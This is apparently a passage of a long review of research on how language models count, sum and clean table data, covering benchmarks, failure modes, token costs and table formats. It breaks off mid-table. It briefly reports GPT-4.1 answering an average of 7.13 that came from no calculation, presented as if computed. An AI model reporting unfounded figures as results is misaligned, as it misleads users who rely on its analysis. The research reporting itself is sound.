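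Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count, but in the smaller Llama it replaced one wrong number with another: the leading candidate for the answer was 12 before the block and 8 after it. The readout is also based on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 apples each. More apples make a longer prompt, so the readout may track length instead of the count. Dai and Fan checked for this by mixing the counted item with others, and found that count and length could be read separately.

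The two studies also describe different kinds of failure. Three of Venkatesh's models get stuck on a fixed answer at ten items, and putting commas between the words fixes this in two of them. Dai and Fan describe a limit at which the internal signal weakens. The results agree where the studies overlap. With commas, Dai and Fan put the smaller Llama's capacity at 2 items and the larger one's at 24, and Venkatesh found that the smaller one still failed at ten while the larger one succeeded.

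### From identical items to table rows

Some tables are close to a string of identical items, such as a survey export with a single column of yes and no answers and no respondent numbers. But most tables have an order number, a name or a date in each row, which a model can refer to in its written reasoning.

Dai and Fan tested three tasks in which the model can tie each intermediate result to a specific line of the input. The model had to apply a list of increases and decreases to a starting value, follow a chain of words in which each word points to the next, and track the state of a small machine that changes state with each word it receives. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the running total correctly through 320 updates, the longest list in the test, and followed chains of up to 299 words. GPT-5.6 Terra reached 320 steps on all three tasks with at least 95% accuracy, even though its counting capacity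 was 115. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the exception, with a limit for running totals (276) below its counting capacity.

A model reading the delivery log could likewise keep its place by writing "A 1, B 2, C 3". With written reasoning, it should therefore be able to count labelled rows well past its counting capacity, although Dai and Fan didn't test this on tables. A column of row numbers would make counting easier still, because the last number is the count.

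Rates also require counting only the rows that meet a condition, which is harder than counting every row for a model that answers immediately. When Dai and Fan mixed the counted item with others, accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, even at counts the same models handled easily in uniform sequences. In a similar test, Venkatesh replaced the "apple" in the middle of the list with "banana" and asked for the number of apples. All five models got it wrong when the words were separated by spaces. One of the two that could count ten apples still answered 10 after the replacement.

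*How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on real tables of about 4,000 tokens. The model answered 49.75% of counting questions correctly, compared with 68.72% for looking up a single entry, 35.86% for sums and 32.83% for averages. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these percentages are out of date, but they show that counting was easier than adding for the same model. The scores for averages and sums are close, as you would expect if most wrong averages start with a wrong sum.

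Newer models still struggle to work out the size of a table from an image. *TABVERSE* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, found that counting columns, which are usually far fewer than rows, was among the easiest tasks, but working out the table's overall size remained difficult.

### What the items mean

If a model needed only names to keep its place, it should count a list of different cities easily. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on lists without duplicates. The items were addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis, separated by vertical bars. For each model, the paper measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of item.

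The gap between the best and worst scores across six kinds of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Chance alone produces some gap, because this difference is never negative. The published gaps are all multiples of 1/80, which suggests 80 lists for each kind of item. If so, and if true accuracy were 50% for every kind, the average gap would be about 14 points, and one gap in twenty would exceed 23. The gap for o3 is well above 23 points and Claude's is borderline, while the other two could be noise.

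Ríos-García and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. Telling o3 and Claude which separator to look for, or putting tags around every item, made almost no difference. The gap also remained when the lists were the same length in tokens. Most of the models were better at tagging the items than at counting them, so they could usually tell where each item began and ended.

More reasoning effort didn't noticeably raise o3's accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that written reasoning lets a model count anything with a name, unless o3 didn't number the items. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that additional training on unrelated data changed which kinds of items a model miscounted, so a user can't assume that the same columns will stay safe after further training. In a customer table, a model could give different totals for the number of addresses and the number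 of phone numbers in the same rows.

### Sorting and tallying long inputs

A column may also contain free text, such as customer comments. To work out what share of them are complaints, a model has to classify every comment before it can count them. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built around this kind of task.

The main part of Oolong uses ten existing collections of short texts with known labels, such as text messages labelled as spam or not spam. Bertsch and colleagues string many of these texts together and give each a date and a user number, but leave out the labels. Some questions are about how many texts have a certain label or which label is most common. Others are about particular users or changes over time. For the spam collection, an input of 128,000 tokens holds over 2,000 messages.

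An exact answer gets full marks, and a number that is off by d scores 0.75 to the power of d, so an error of one scores 0.75 and an error of ten scores about 0.06. This is strict for anyone who only needs a rate, because a count of 1,010 instead of 1,000 changes a percentage very little. Guessing can also raise the score, since a model can sometimes guess the most common label. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half the answers were right.

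The original test covered nine models from 2025 or earlier, and all of them scored under 50 at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5 fell from 85.56 at 8,000 tokens to 46.36 at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 4, which scored highest at 128,000, fell from 74.43 to 48.02. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 88.13 to 25.06, but much of that drop occurred because its reasoning exceeded the output limit, leaving no answer to mark.

Bertsch and colleagues then gave GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-nano the correct label for every text. Each text was now much like a table row with a category column, and the models had little to do except find the relevant rows and count them. Their scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gains weren't consistently larger for longer inputs. The labels would have eliminated classification mistakes, so most of the difficulty must lie in finding and counting the rows.

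Newer models do better. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64% by direct reading on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so its lead over GPT-5's 46% is probably real, but the size of the lead is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% to 86% with software that let it search the input or process it in parts. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares GPT-5 reading the full text (59.22%) with a coding agent (71.75%) on 199 questions of widely varying length. In October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* still described Oolong as a benchmark that the best models had not saturated.

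## Missing, malformed and inconsistent values

Most of the tests of sums and counts used tables in which every cell was correct. Real tables contain blanks, typing errors and stray units, so before calculating anything, someone has to decide which cells are wrong and whether to correct them or drop their rows.

The delivery log lists 12 days for order E and 2 to 6 days for the others. The mean is 5 days if the 12 is right and 3.33 if a clerk meant to type 2. An analyst who can't tell and drops the row gets 3.6. Each mean is easy to calculate, but nothing in the log shows which one to use.

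Fadlallah (2026), in *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference*, points out that an unusual value may be an error, a rare but valid observation, or an undocumented convention. Fadlallah therefore separates flagging a value from changing it, which needs stronger evidence.

### Five kinds of flaw

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, built a benchmark to test how models handle such cells. They distinguish five kinds of flaw, which a table of taxi rides can illustrate:

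| Kind of flaw | Example cell |
|---|---|
| Missing data | An empty distance |
| Bad value | A fare of −1.00 |
| Outlier | A fare of $10,000 for a short ride |
| Inconsistent formatting | "$18.50" in a column of plain numbers |
| Inconsistent logic | A drop-off time earlier than the pick-up time |

Inconsistent logic is the hardest kind of error to spot, because each of the two times looks fine until someone compares them.

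Data scientists collected and cleaned 27 public tables for RADAR and wrote 53 questions about them. For each question, they wrote programs that each plant one kind of flaw in at most 10% of the rows. The programs target cells that matter to the question, so a calculation that ignores the flaw gives a wrong answer or fails. Each program also produces a repaired table, which is the source of the answer key. Text and whole numbers must match the key exactly, and decimals may be off by one in the last place.

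In the repaired tables, a value is corrected if the rest of the table determines it, and otherwise the row is dropped. For example, one table gives the age gap between Gene Kelly and Leslie Caron in *An American in Paris* as 105 years. Their birth years, 1912 and 1931, are in the same row, so the right value is 19. If a fare reads −1.00 and no other cell helps to reconstruct it, the row is dropped.

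Outside a benchmark, dropping rows with missing values can distort the answer, depending on why the values are missing. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes the three standard cases. In the first, values are missing completely at random, and dropping the rows makes a mean less precise but doesn't bias it. In the second, whether a value is missing depends on another column. If one warehouse's scanner fails more often than another's, for example, the mean over the remaining rows gives that warehouse too little weight. In the third, whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. If the log leaves the number of days blank until an order arrives, the slowest orders are the most likely to be blank, and dropping them makes deliveries look faster than they are.

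### How models from 2025 scored

Gu and colleagues tested nine models from spring 2025 or earlier on tables of about 8,000 tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the strongest:

| Table | o4-mini, direct reading | o4-mini, code | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct reading | Gemini 2.5 Pro, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.0 | 100 | 71.7 | 84.9 |
| Missing data | 49.1 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 73.6 |
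| Bad values | 58.5 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Outliers | 56.2 | 83.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| Inconsistent formatting | 73.6 | 79.2 | 56.6 | 73.6 |
| Inconsistent logic | 32.1 | 41.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |

Each percentage is based on about 50 tables, so the margin of error is up to 13 points either way. Even so, the fall from 100% on clean tables to 41.1% on tables with inconsistent logic is far too large to be due to chance. The prompt also described all five kinds of flaw and told the models to correct what they could and discard the rest, help that a user who just asks for the average doesn't give.

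Code execution helped most where arithmetic was the obstacle. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on clean tables from 17.0% to 98.1%, but accuracy with code was still only 30.4% on tables with inconsistent logic. In one test without code, GPT-4.1 was asked for the average charge per mile over 171 taxi rides in a clean table. It worked out the charge per mile for ten rides and got an average of 6.80. It then "considered the overall distribution" and answered 7.13, which did not come from any calculation on the table.

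When models read tables directly, their accuracy fell as the tables grew from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and was close to zero at 16,000. At the same number of tokens, models did better on wide tables than on narrow ones. A table with 20 columns has roughly a quarter as many rows as one with 5, and Gu and colleagues observed that models work through a table row by row. When models used code, neither length nor width made much difference.

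Code also helped more with dropping rows than with correcting values. On tables where rows should be dropped, o4-mini's score rose from 49.0% in direct reading to 67.6% with code. On tables where it had to work out a replacement value, its score fell from 47.6% to 44.8%. This is probably because a standard command can delete every row with a blank, but none detects that an age gap contradicts two birth years.

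Standard commands can also damage good data. Given a clean table of an object's positions over time, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program that discarded unusual speeds before averaging the rest, and got the wrong answer. The program used a common rule of thumb based on the interquartile range, the distance between the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted column. The rule discards anything more than 1.5 times that distance beyond either value. In the delivery log, the cutoff would be 9.25 days, so the rule would delete order E whether or not the 12 was correct.

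Formatting fixes carry a similar risk. In a table of films, DeepSeek-V3 removed everything except digits and full stops from the budget column and answered the question correctly. A neighbouring column that the question didn't need contained the cell "$10,823,267 2013 adjusted dollars". On that cell, the same code would have joined the year to the amount and produced a budget of 108 billion dollars, with no error message.

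### Finding the bad rows

A wrong answer on a flawed table could mean that the model failed to detect the flaw, or that it detected the flaw but handled it badly. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) separates the two. Human reviewers marked every cell in 154 of the RADAR tables that was wrong and relevant to the question. They also recorded the right response, either a specific correction or dropping the row.

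The first experiment tested whether models find the bad rows. In each of 60 tables, Zhang and colleagues kept the bad rows together as a block and moved the block to five positions from front to back. The questions didn't depend on row order, so moving the block didn't change the right answer. They measured complete discovery, the share of trials in which the model named every bad row that affected the answer. This measure didn't penalise models for also naming good rows.

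When the models read the table directly, moving the block from the front to the back raised complete discovery from 43.9% to 60.6% for GPT-5 Mini, from 61.1% to 72.8% for Qwen Plus, and from 47.8% to 59.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. When they used code, the increases were only 3 to 7 points and could be due to chance.

More than half of each increase in direct reading came from moving the block out of the first fifth of the table, so avoiding the front seems to matter more than being near the back. This may be because a model builds its internal representation of each token from the tokens before it. When it processes a strange value in the first few rows, it has few earlier values in that column to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the models' internals, so they could not test this.

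Spreading the bad rows apart made them harder to find, even when their average position stayed the same. When the models read the tables directly, the rate at which they found every bad row fell by 16.2 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. The effect was larger in a second set of tables with blank cells, where the rate fell from 80.5% to 48.0% for Qwen-Turbo. The effect of the rows' position was less regular in that set.

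The average share of bad rows found fell much less, from 62.0% to 59.4% for GPT-5 Mini. The model tends to find all or none of the bad rows when they are next to each other, but more often finds only some when they are far apart. Missing even one can make a total wrong.

Finding suspicious values may not require a language model. In Fadlallah's tests on financial, clinical and environmental data with planted errors, a fixed set of profiling rules detected errors better than any set-up with a language model. Neither approach scored high on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms, with the rules scoring 0.561 and the best language model set-up 0.421.

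### Deciding what to do with them

In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models three versions of each of the 154 tables. One was the original. In another, they labelled every relevant wrong cell as an error but left its value unchanged, and told the model in the prompt to correct the value or exclude its row. The third already contained the reviewers' repairs.

| Model and method | Original table | Errors marked | Errors repaired |
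|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, code | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen Plus, code | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, code | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, direct reading | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| Qwen Plus, direct reading | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5, direct reading | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |

With code, the models could nearly always do the calculation once someone had repaired the table. Scores rose by 8 to 11 points when the models were told exactly where the errors were, though that gain might be chance. Repairing the errors added another 39.0 to 59.1 points. The models therefore struggled mostly with choosing the right correction, or with recognising that there wasn't one and dropping the row. When they read the tables directly, they still got 32.5% to 70.8% of the repaired tables wrong, because they had to do the arithmetic themselves.

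The gap may somewhat overstate the problem. The answer key accepts only one repair for each flaw, although Gu and colleagues tried to choose flaws with an objectively correct response. The labels also turn numbers into text, so a program has to remove the labels before it can calculate. Neither seems likely to account for 39 points or more.

Newer models also detect errors better than they repair them. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 20 rows at a time and asked them to list corrections without using code. One table listed American hospitals, with some letters and digits replaced by an x. In the columns that identify a hospital, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an F1 of 1.0 for detecting the errors and 0.88 for repairing them. When Yang and colleagues replaced the real names with invented names made of random syllables, detection fell to 0.73 and repair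 to 0.16.

The model had evidently been repairing many names from memory. Some of the repairs it could no longer make were impossible from the table alone, because nothing in it determines a missing digit in a random phone number. But accuracy also fell when the table still held the evidence. In a table of films, some year cells held three consecutive years, and the middle one was usually right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly for 91% of real films but only 18% of films with invented names, although the years were identical. GPT-6.1 Sol did better with the invented hospitals, whose names were all built from 24 syllables. It restored 74 of the 95 names that could be worked out from this pattern.

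Mangussi and colleagues found a similar pattern when models filled in blank cells. Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat standard statistical methods on well-known public datasets. On synthetic data, which the models can't have seen before, they did worse than MICE, a method that predicts each incomplete column from the others. A company's own records are more like the synthetic data, in that the models are unlikely to have seen them.

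Memory can also lead a model to overwrite values that the user wants to keep. Yang and colleagues changed the directors of 57 well-known films, such as listing Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and treated the altered table as correct. When asked only to clean the table, the four commercial models restored the real director in 68% to 100% of these entries, which would be a good correction in an ordinary film table. When the prompt said that evidence in the table took priority over outside knowledge, Qwen3.8-Max still changed 23 of the 57, while GPT-6.1 Sol changed none.

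### Inspecting shuffled copies

A model's chance of finding a bad row may depend on where the row is, so Zhang and colleagues built a procedure that shows the model five copies of the table, each with its rows in a random order. The model inspects each copy by direct reading in a separate conversation. A program matches the reported rows to the original table and merges the five lists. The model then gets the original table, the merged list and detailed instructions for handling each kind of flaw. It uses code to check every suspect row, and it corrects the row, drops it or leaves it alone before answering the question.

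On all 313 tables in this part of RADAR, the procedure beat a model that simply used code by 3.8 to 18.5 points:

| Model | Code alone | With shuffled copies and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% |
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% |

The gain for GPT-5 Mini could be due to chance. The procedure also adds five inspections and one step for the repairs. Each inspection includes the whole table, so for a table of 8,000 tokens, the five together add at least 40,000 input tokens.

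Shuffling accounts for only part of the improvement. With the instructions but no inspections, Qwen Plus scored 57.5%. Five inspections of the table in its original order raised the score to 60.7%, and five inspections in shuffled order raised it to 64.9%. Shuffling clearly helped the model find errors, since complete discovery rose from 58.9% with the original order to 78.7%. But the 4.2-point gain in accuracy from shuffling is within the margin of error.

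Finding more of the bad rows helps only to a limited extent, because the model still has to handle them correctly. Qwen Plus gave a wrong answer for 39 of the 111 tables in which the five shuffled inspections had found every relevant bad row. The inspections also raised false alarms. In 10 of 13 tables where no error affected the answer, they flagged at least one row.

### When the table can't answer the question

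Every RADAR question can be answered once the model has corrected or dropped the bad rows, but in practice a flaw can also make a question unanswerable. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates such cases by deleting values or columns that a question needs, entering conflicting values for the same fact, or giving two different columns the same name. The model should then say what is missing or ask the user.

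All eight models tested could run code. A model got full marks for declining to answer and giving the right reason, and half marks for noticing the problem but answering anyway. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 24.21%. Models rarely noticed conflicting values. If the delivery log listed order E twice, once with 12 days and once with 2, a program that averaged every row would return 4.57 without warning.

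## Table size, tokens and cost

Having a model inspect five shuffled copies of a table is affordable when the table takes 8,000 tokens. Many business tables are far longer, and a model reading a table directly has to process every row for every question. A long table may not fit in the context window. Even if it fits, each question may cost too much, and the model may still read the table inaccurately.

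### From rows to tokens

The number of input tokens is roughly:

tokens = rows × columns × tokens per cell

Three tokens per cell, including the comma or other separator, is a reasonable assumption for CSV. In a 2025 test, a table of 1,000 employee records with eight columns took 19,524 tokens, or 2.4 per cell. Cells with long names, exact timestamps or comments take more.

At three tokens per cell, a row with 12 columns takes 36 tokens, and 10,000 such rows take 360,000. A context window of a million tokens holds at most 27,777 of these rows, with no room left for a question or an answer, while an Excel worksheet can have up to 1,048,576 rows.

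In practice fewer rows fit, because the answer needs part of the window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens. The prompt can fill 922,000 of them, which is enough for 25,611 rows. ChatGPT Enterprise allows 110,000 tokens for uploaded documents, which is enough for 3,055 rows.

### The price of a question

Developers pay separately for input and output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list the same basic prices for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026: $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Reading the 10,000-row table therefore costs $2.88 in input tokens. Asking ten questions one at a time costs $28.80 in input tokens, because the model rereads the table for each question.

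Caching makes repeated questions about the same table cheaper. The provider stores the processed table and charges a much lower rate for it when later prompts begin with the same text. Storing the table costs extra, which raises the cost of the first question to $3.60 with either of these models, but caching saves money overall from the second question on.

| Model | One question, no cache | Ten questions, no cache | Ten questions, cached |
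|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.88 | $28.80 | $4.25 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.88 | $28.80 | $4.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.72 | $7.20 | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.18 | $1.80 | $0.39 |

These totals cover only the table and assume that the cache lasts through all ten questions. Anthropic's price is for a cache that expires after five minutes, and OpenAI's is for one that expires after thirty. An analyst who lets the cache expire before every question pays the storage price ten times. With Fable 5.2 that comes to $36, which is more than it would cost without caching. Caching doesn't help with shuffled copies, because their text differs from the first row onwards. Five inspections of this table, each in a different order, would cost $14.40.

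Putting all ten questions into one prompt would also avoid paying for the table ten times, but it may make the answers worse. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models two unrelated olympiad-level maths problems in one message. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 82.8% when each problem came alone to 67.0% when they came together, and GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 73.8% to 64.0%.

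Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so going from 2,770 rows to 2,800 raises the cost of reading a table from about one cent to about five. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI doubles the input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so the 10,000-row table costs $7.20. The price list includes no such surcharge for GPT-6.2 Astra.

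Having a model write out a running total costs more than having it read the table. A line such as "48,154 + 3,355 = 51,509" takes about 12 tokens, so 10,000 rows take 120,000 output tokens, which cost $4.80 at $40 per million. Caching doesn't reduce the price of output. GPT-6 Astra can also write at most 128,000 tokens, so it would reach its limit at about 10,700 rows, although more than twice as many fit in its prompt.

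The total would probably be wrong anyway. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect score on 100-row columns suggested an error rate below one in 2,700 additions. At exactly one error in 2,700, a model would complete 10,000 additions without a mistake only 2.5% of the time.

### Keeping the table out of the prompt

With code execution, the model needs only the column names and a few rows. Five rows of the example table take 180 tokens. Suppose the instructions, the sample, the program and its output add up to 1,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra would then cost 2.4 cents, plus the 3 cents OpenAI charges for a 20-minute session on its smallest virtual machine. The total is 5.4 cents whether the table has 1,000 rows or 100,000.

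On these assumptions, direct reading is cheaper only for tables of up to about 190 rows if the model answers immediately, or up to about 70 rows if it writes a running total.

The saving depends on what the program prints. Printing a single mean adds a few tokens to the conversation, while printing the whole table puts all 360,000 tokens back into the prompt.

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, gives the example of a model asked which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget in the third quarter. In the ordinary approach, the model requests each person's expenses separately, which puts more than 2,000 expense lines in its context window. It then has to add up each person's spending by direct reading and compare the total with the limit for that person's level.

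In the alternative approach, Claude writes a Python program that requests the same records, adds them up and keeps only the people over their limit. The program pauses whenever it needs data, which go to it instead of to the model. Claude receives a list of two or three names with their amounts.

Anthropic reports that a program reduced 200 KB of raw expense data to 1 KB of results, although elsewhere its post gives the size of the expense lines as more than 50 KB. At about four characters per token, 200 KB is roughly 50,000 tokens and 1 KB is about 250. At $8 per million input tokens, the input cost falls from 40 cents to 0.2 cents, not counting the cost of writing the program.

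The post also reports a much smaller average saving of 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens, on complex research tasks, where the model probably needs to read much of the material itself. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions, so the gain could be due to chance.

*When Data is for Agents workshop summary* (2026) reports a similar result from an informal test at a workshop in July 2026. Participants found that letting a coding agent fetch data as needed cost 2.5 to 25 times less than supplying everything at once, for the same accuracy. They had found no difference in their first attempt because the prompt had mistakenly supplied all the data in both cases.

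### CSV, JSON and newer formats

*JTON* (2026) points out that JSON adds to the cost by repeating the column names in every row. If each name, with its quotation marks and colon, takes three tokens, JSON doubles the example table to 720,000 tokens and the price of reading it to $5.76.

*JTON* proposes a compact format that gives the column names once, as CSV does, but keeps JSON's distinction between numbers and text. The format takes 15% to 60% fewer tokens than JSON without spaces, depending on the table. Across ten models, it used 32% fewer tokens with practically no change in accuracy, which was 0.3 percentage points higher.

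The extra tokens in JSON could still be worth paying for if they help a model match values to columns. The 2025 test with 1,000 employee records seemed to show that they do. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answered 1,000 questions about the records in each of 11 formats. It got 44.3% right with CSV, the shortest format, and 60.7% with the best format, a form of Markdown that puts each value on its own line after the column name. That format took 2.7 times as many tokens as CSV.

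The designer of that test made the table long enough to bring accuracy down to about 50%, where differences between formats are easiest to see. Another programmer built a similar test, with 100 questions about 1,000 rows, and tried larger models on the winning format. GPT-5 answered all 100 correctly, compared with 93 for GPT-4.1, 72 for GPT-4.1 mini and 52 for GPT-4.1 nano.

GPT-5 also got every question right with CSV and JSON, and 999 out of 1,000 in a longer run. With a table of 100 rows, even GPT-4.1 nano scored above 95% with both CSV and the winning format. Changing the format therefore changed accuracy by about 16 points, while changing the model or the number of rows changed it by more than 40. All of these questions asked for a single value, so the results apply to lookups and don't carry over to sums.

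Tests with newer models also find small differences in average accuracy:

- In *LTEM*, five models including GPT-5 scored 80.8% with CSV and 77.7% with LaTeX on small tables that took about 149 tokens in CSV. On a second set of tables, accuracy fell in every format, and *LTEM* found that the ranking of the formats depended more on the data.
- *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML and Markdown tables in 11 agents that search a large collection of documents. HTML did better in seven of them, usually by little. GPT-5.4 scored 51.1% with HTML and 50.4% with Markdown.
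- McMillan (2026) ran 9,649 trials with 11 models and four formats, including TOON, another compact alternative to JSON. *Notation Matters* (2026) gives the result for format as p = 0.484, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about half the time.

The models in McMillan's study wrote database queries from descriptions of a database, so they had no data to add up. Willison (2026) summarises the study in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* as finding that the choice of model had the biggest effect.

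The best format may also depend on the question. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON made models better at looking up values but worse at ordered computations across several rows. The paper suggests that a nearby column name makes a value easier to identify, but hundreds of repeated names draw the model's attention away from the numbers. This remains a hypothesis because the evidence is a correlation between attention patterns and scores.

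A surprising score for one format can also come from how the data was converted. In a GitHub benchmark from December 2025, thoeltig found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 71.96% with YAML and 24.67% with Markdown. The YAML took 2.62 times as many tokens as CSV, while the Markdown took half as many as CSV. A Markdown table normally takes more tokens than CSV because of its extra bars and separator line, which suggests that some of the data was missing from the Markdown file.

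A model can have similar average accuracy with two formats and still answer many questions differently. If it is 80% accurate with each, up to 40% of its answers may differ, because it can get a different fifth of the questions wrong each time. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) measured such changes in seven models, including GPT-6 Luna. One task was to classify each row of a table, for example by predicting whether a blood donor would give again.

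Rewriting a row as a list, sentences, JSON or Markdown changed 12% to 21% of these decisions, and reordering the columns changed 15% to 23%. For the models with downloadable weights, a format change altered about ten times as many decisions as sending the identical request twice. Yet overall accuracy changed by less than a point in some models and by at most 7 points in others, because the changes fell mostly on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong. Average accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide when choosing a format for a thousand tables, but someone asking one question about one table could get a different answer just by saving the file in another format.

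### The same question in a longer prompt

For a table with 12 columns, the limits on size are far apart:

| Limit | Rows |
|---|---|
| A million-token window is full | 27,777 |
| Input costs $1 per question at $8 per million tokens | 3,472 |
| The table reaches 16,000 tokens, where direct reading in RADAR was close to 0% correct | 444 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's column sums broke down in McKinney's test | 20 to 25 |

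The last two rows describe models from 2025 on particular tasks, and GPT-5's near-perfect lookups in 1,000 rows show how much performance depends on the task. The table also doesn't separate two possible causes of failure, since adding rows both lengthens the prompt and gives the model more numbers to add or check. To test whether length alone causes failures, researchers keep the problem the same and add irrelevant text.

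In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a task similar to reading a table. The model was given the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them. They inserted essays on unrelated subjects between the values and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the values and the question to check that it could still find them.

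With the inserted text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the sums fell by 59 points from 96%, and Mistral-7B's fell by 44 points from 68%. Their scores for reciting the numbers exactly fell by only 8 and 2 points respectively.

The effect remained when blank spaces replaced the essays. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x2 and couldn't work out x3. The effect also remained when Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the inserted tokens, which leaves only the greater distance between the numbers and the question to explain it. Larger models did better. GPT-4o and Gemini still got every three-variable sum right with 30,000 blank tokens, although both lost accuracy on some other tasks.

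The rows of a real table are harder to ignore than blank space because almost every row is a near match for the others, with the same columns and similar values. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber) tested 18 models from 2025 or earlier on finding one sentence in a long text. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell further when the text also contained near matches, such as advice from a college professor when the question was about advice from a college classmate.

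Results differ on whether position matters. Hong and colleagues tried 11 positions for the sentence and found no notable difference. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and a third model, Jev, did worst when the relevant sentence was near the middle. In the RADAR tables, models had the most trouble finding bad rows at the front. Users therefore can't assume that models will handle any particular part of a table reliably.

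Newer models still lose accuracy in longer prompts, but by varying amounts. Rodionov and colleagues put a long extract from Shakespeare's plays in front of each of 400 maths problems. Accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0% for GPT-OSS-120B, from 74.5% to 67.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, and from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The drop for Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance.

All the models wrote less reasoning after the extract. GPT-OSS-120B used an average of 11,876 reasoning tokens instead of 24,180. Rodionov and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote 12% less reasoning before its first candidate answer and 36% less after it, so it was mostly cutting its double-checking. They did not test tables, but if the same thing happens there, a model will check its total least carefully when the table is long and an error is most likely.

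Other recent results suggest that prompt length matters less than the amount of work a task requires. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Several did well on the easier tasks but failed as the tasks got harder.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied prompt length and the number of steps separately, in tasks of 2 to 32 interdependent steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64, which would reduce an 80% success rate to 72%. Padding the prompt with extra text lowered success overall, but success still fell at about the same rate as steps were added. Shortening the prompt made success fall faster with the number of steps, so cutting context indiscriminately isn't a remedy.

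These results mean that, for a column sum, extra rows reduce accuracy mainly because they require more additions, and unused columns reduce it somewhat further. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o copy out the relevant material first and answer from the copy, which improved its results on a standard test of long prompts by up to 4%. That works well for a question about five rows. When the question concerns all 10,000, the user can do something similar by deleting the other eleven columns before pasting the table. This cuts the prompt from 360,000 tokens to about 30,000 and the price from $2.88 to 24 cents, but the model still has to add 10,000 numbers.

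## Conclusions the data do not support, and why they look right

Cutting a table down to one column makes questions about it cheaper to answer and may make the answers more accurate, but a model can still give a number or claim that has no basis in the rows.

### Four kinds of unsupported conclusion

Unsupported conclusions, such as the remark that the warehouse's deliveries are getting slower, come in four kinds. The examples here are replies a model might give about the delivery log:

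| Kind | Example | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Invented figure | "Two of the nine orders were late, or 22%" | The log has six orders |
| Claim from column names or background knowledge | "Express orders arrived sooner", if the log had a column called "express" | The claim stays the same when the numbers change |
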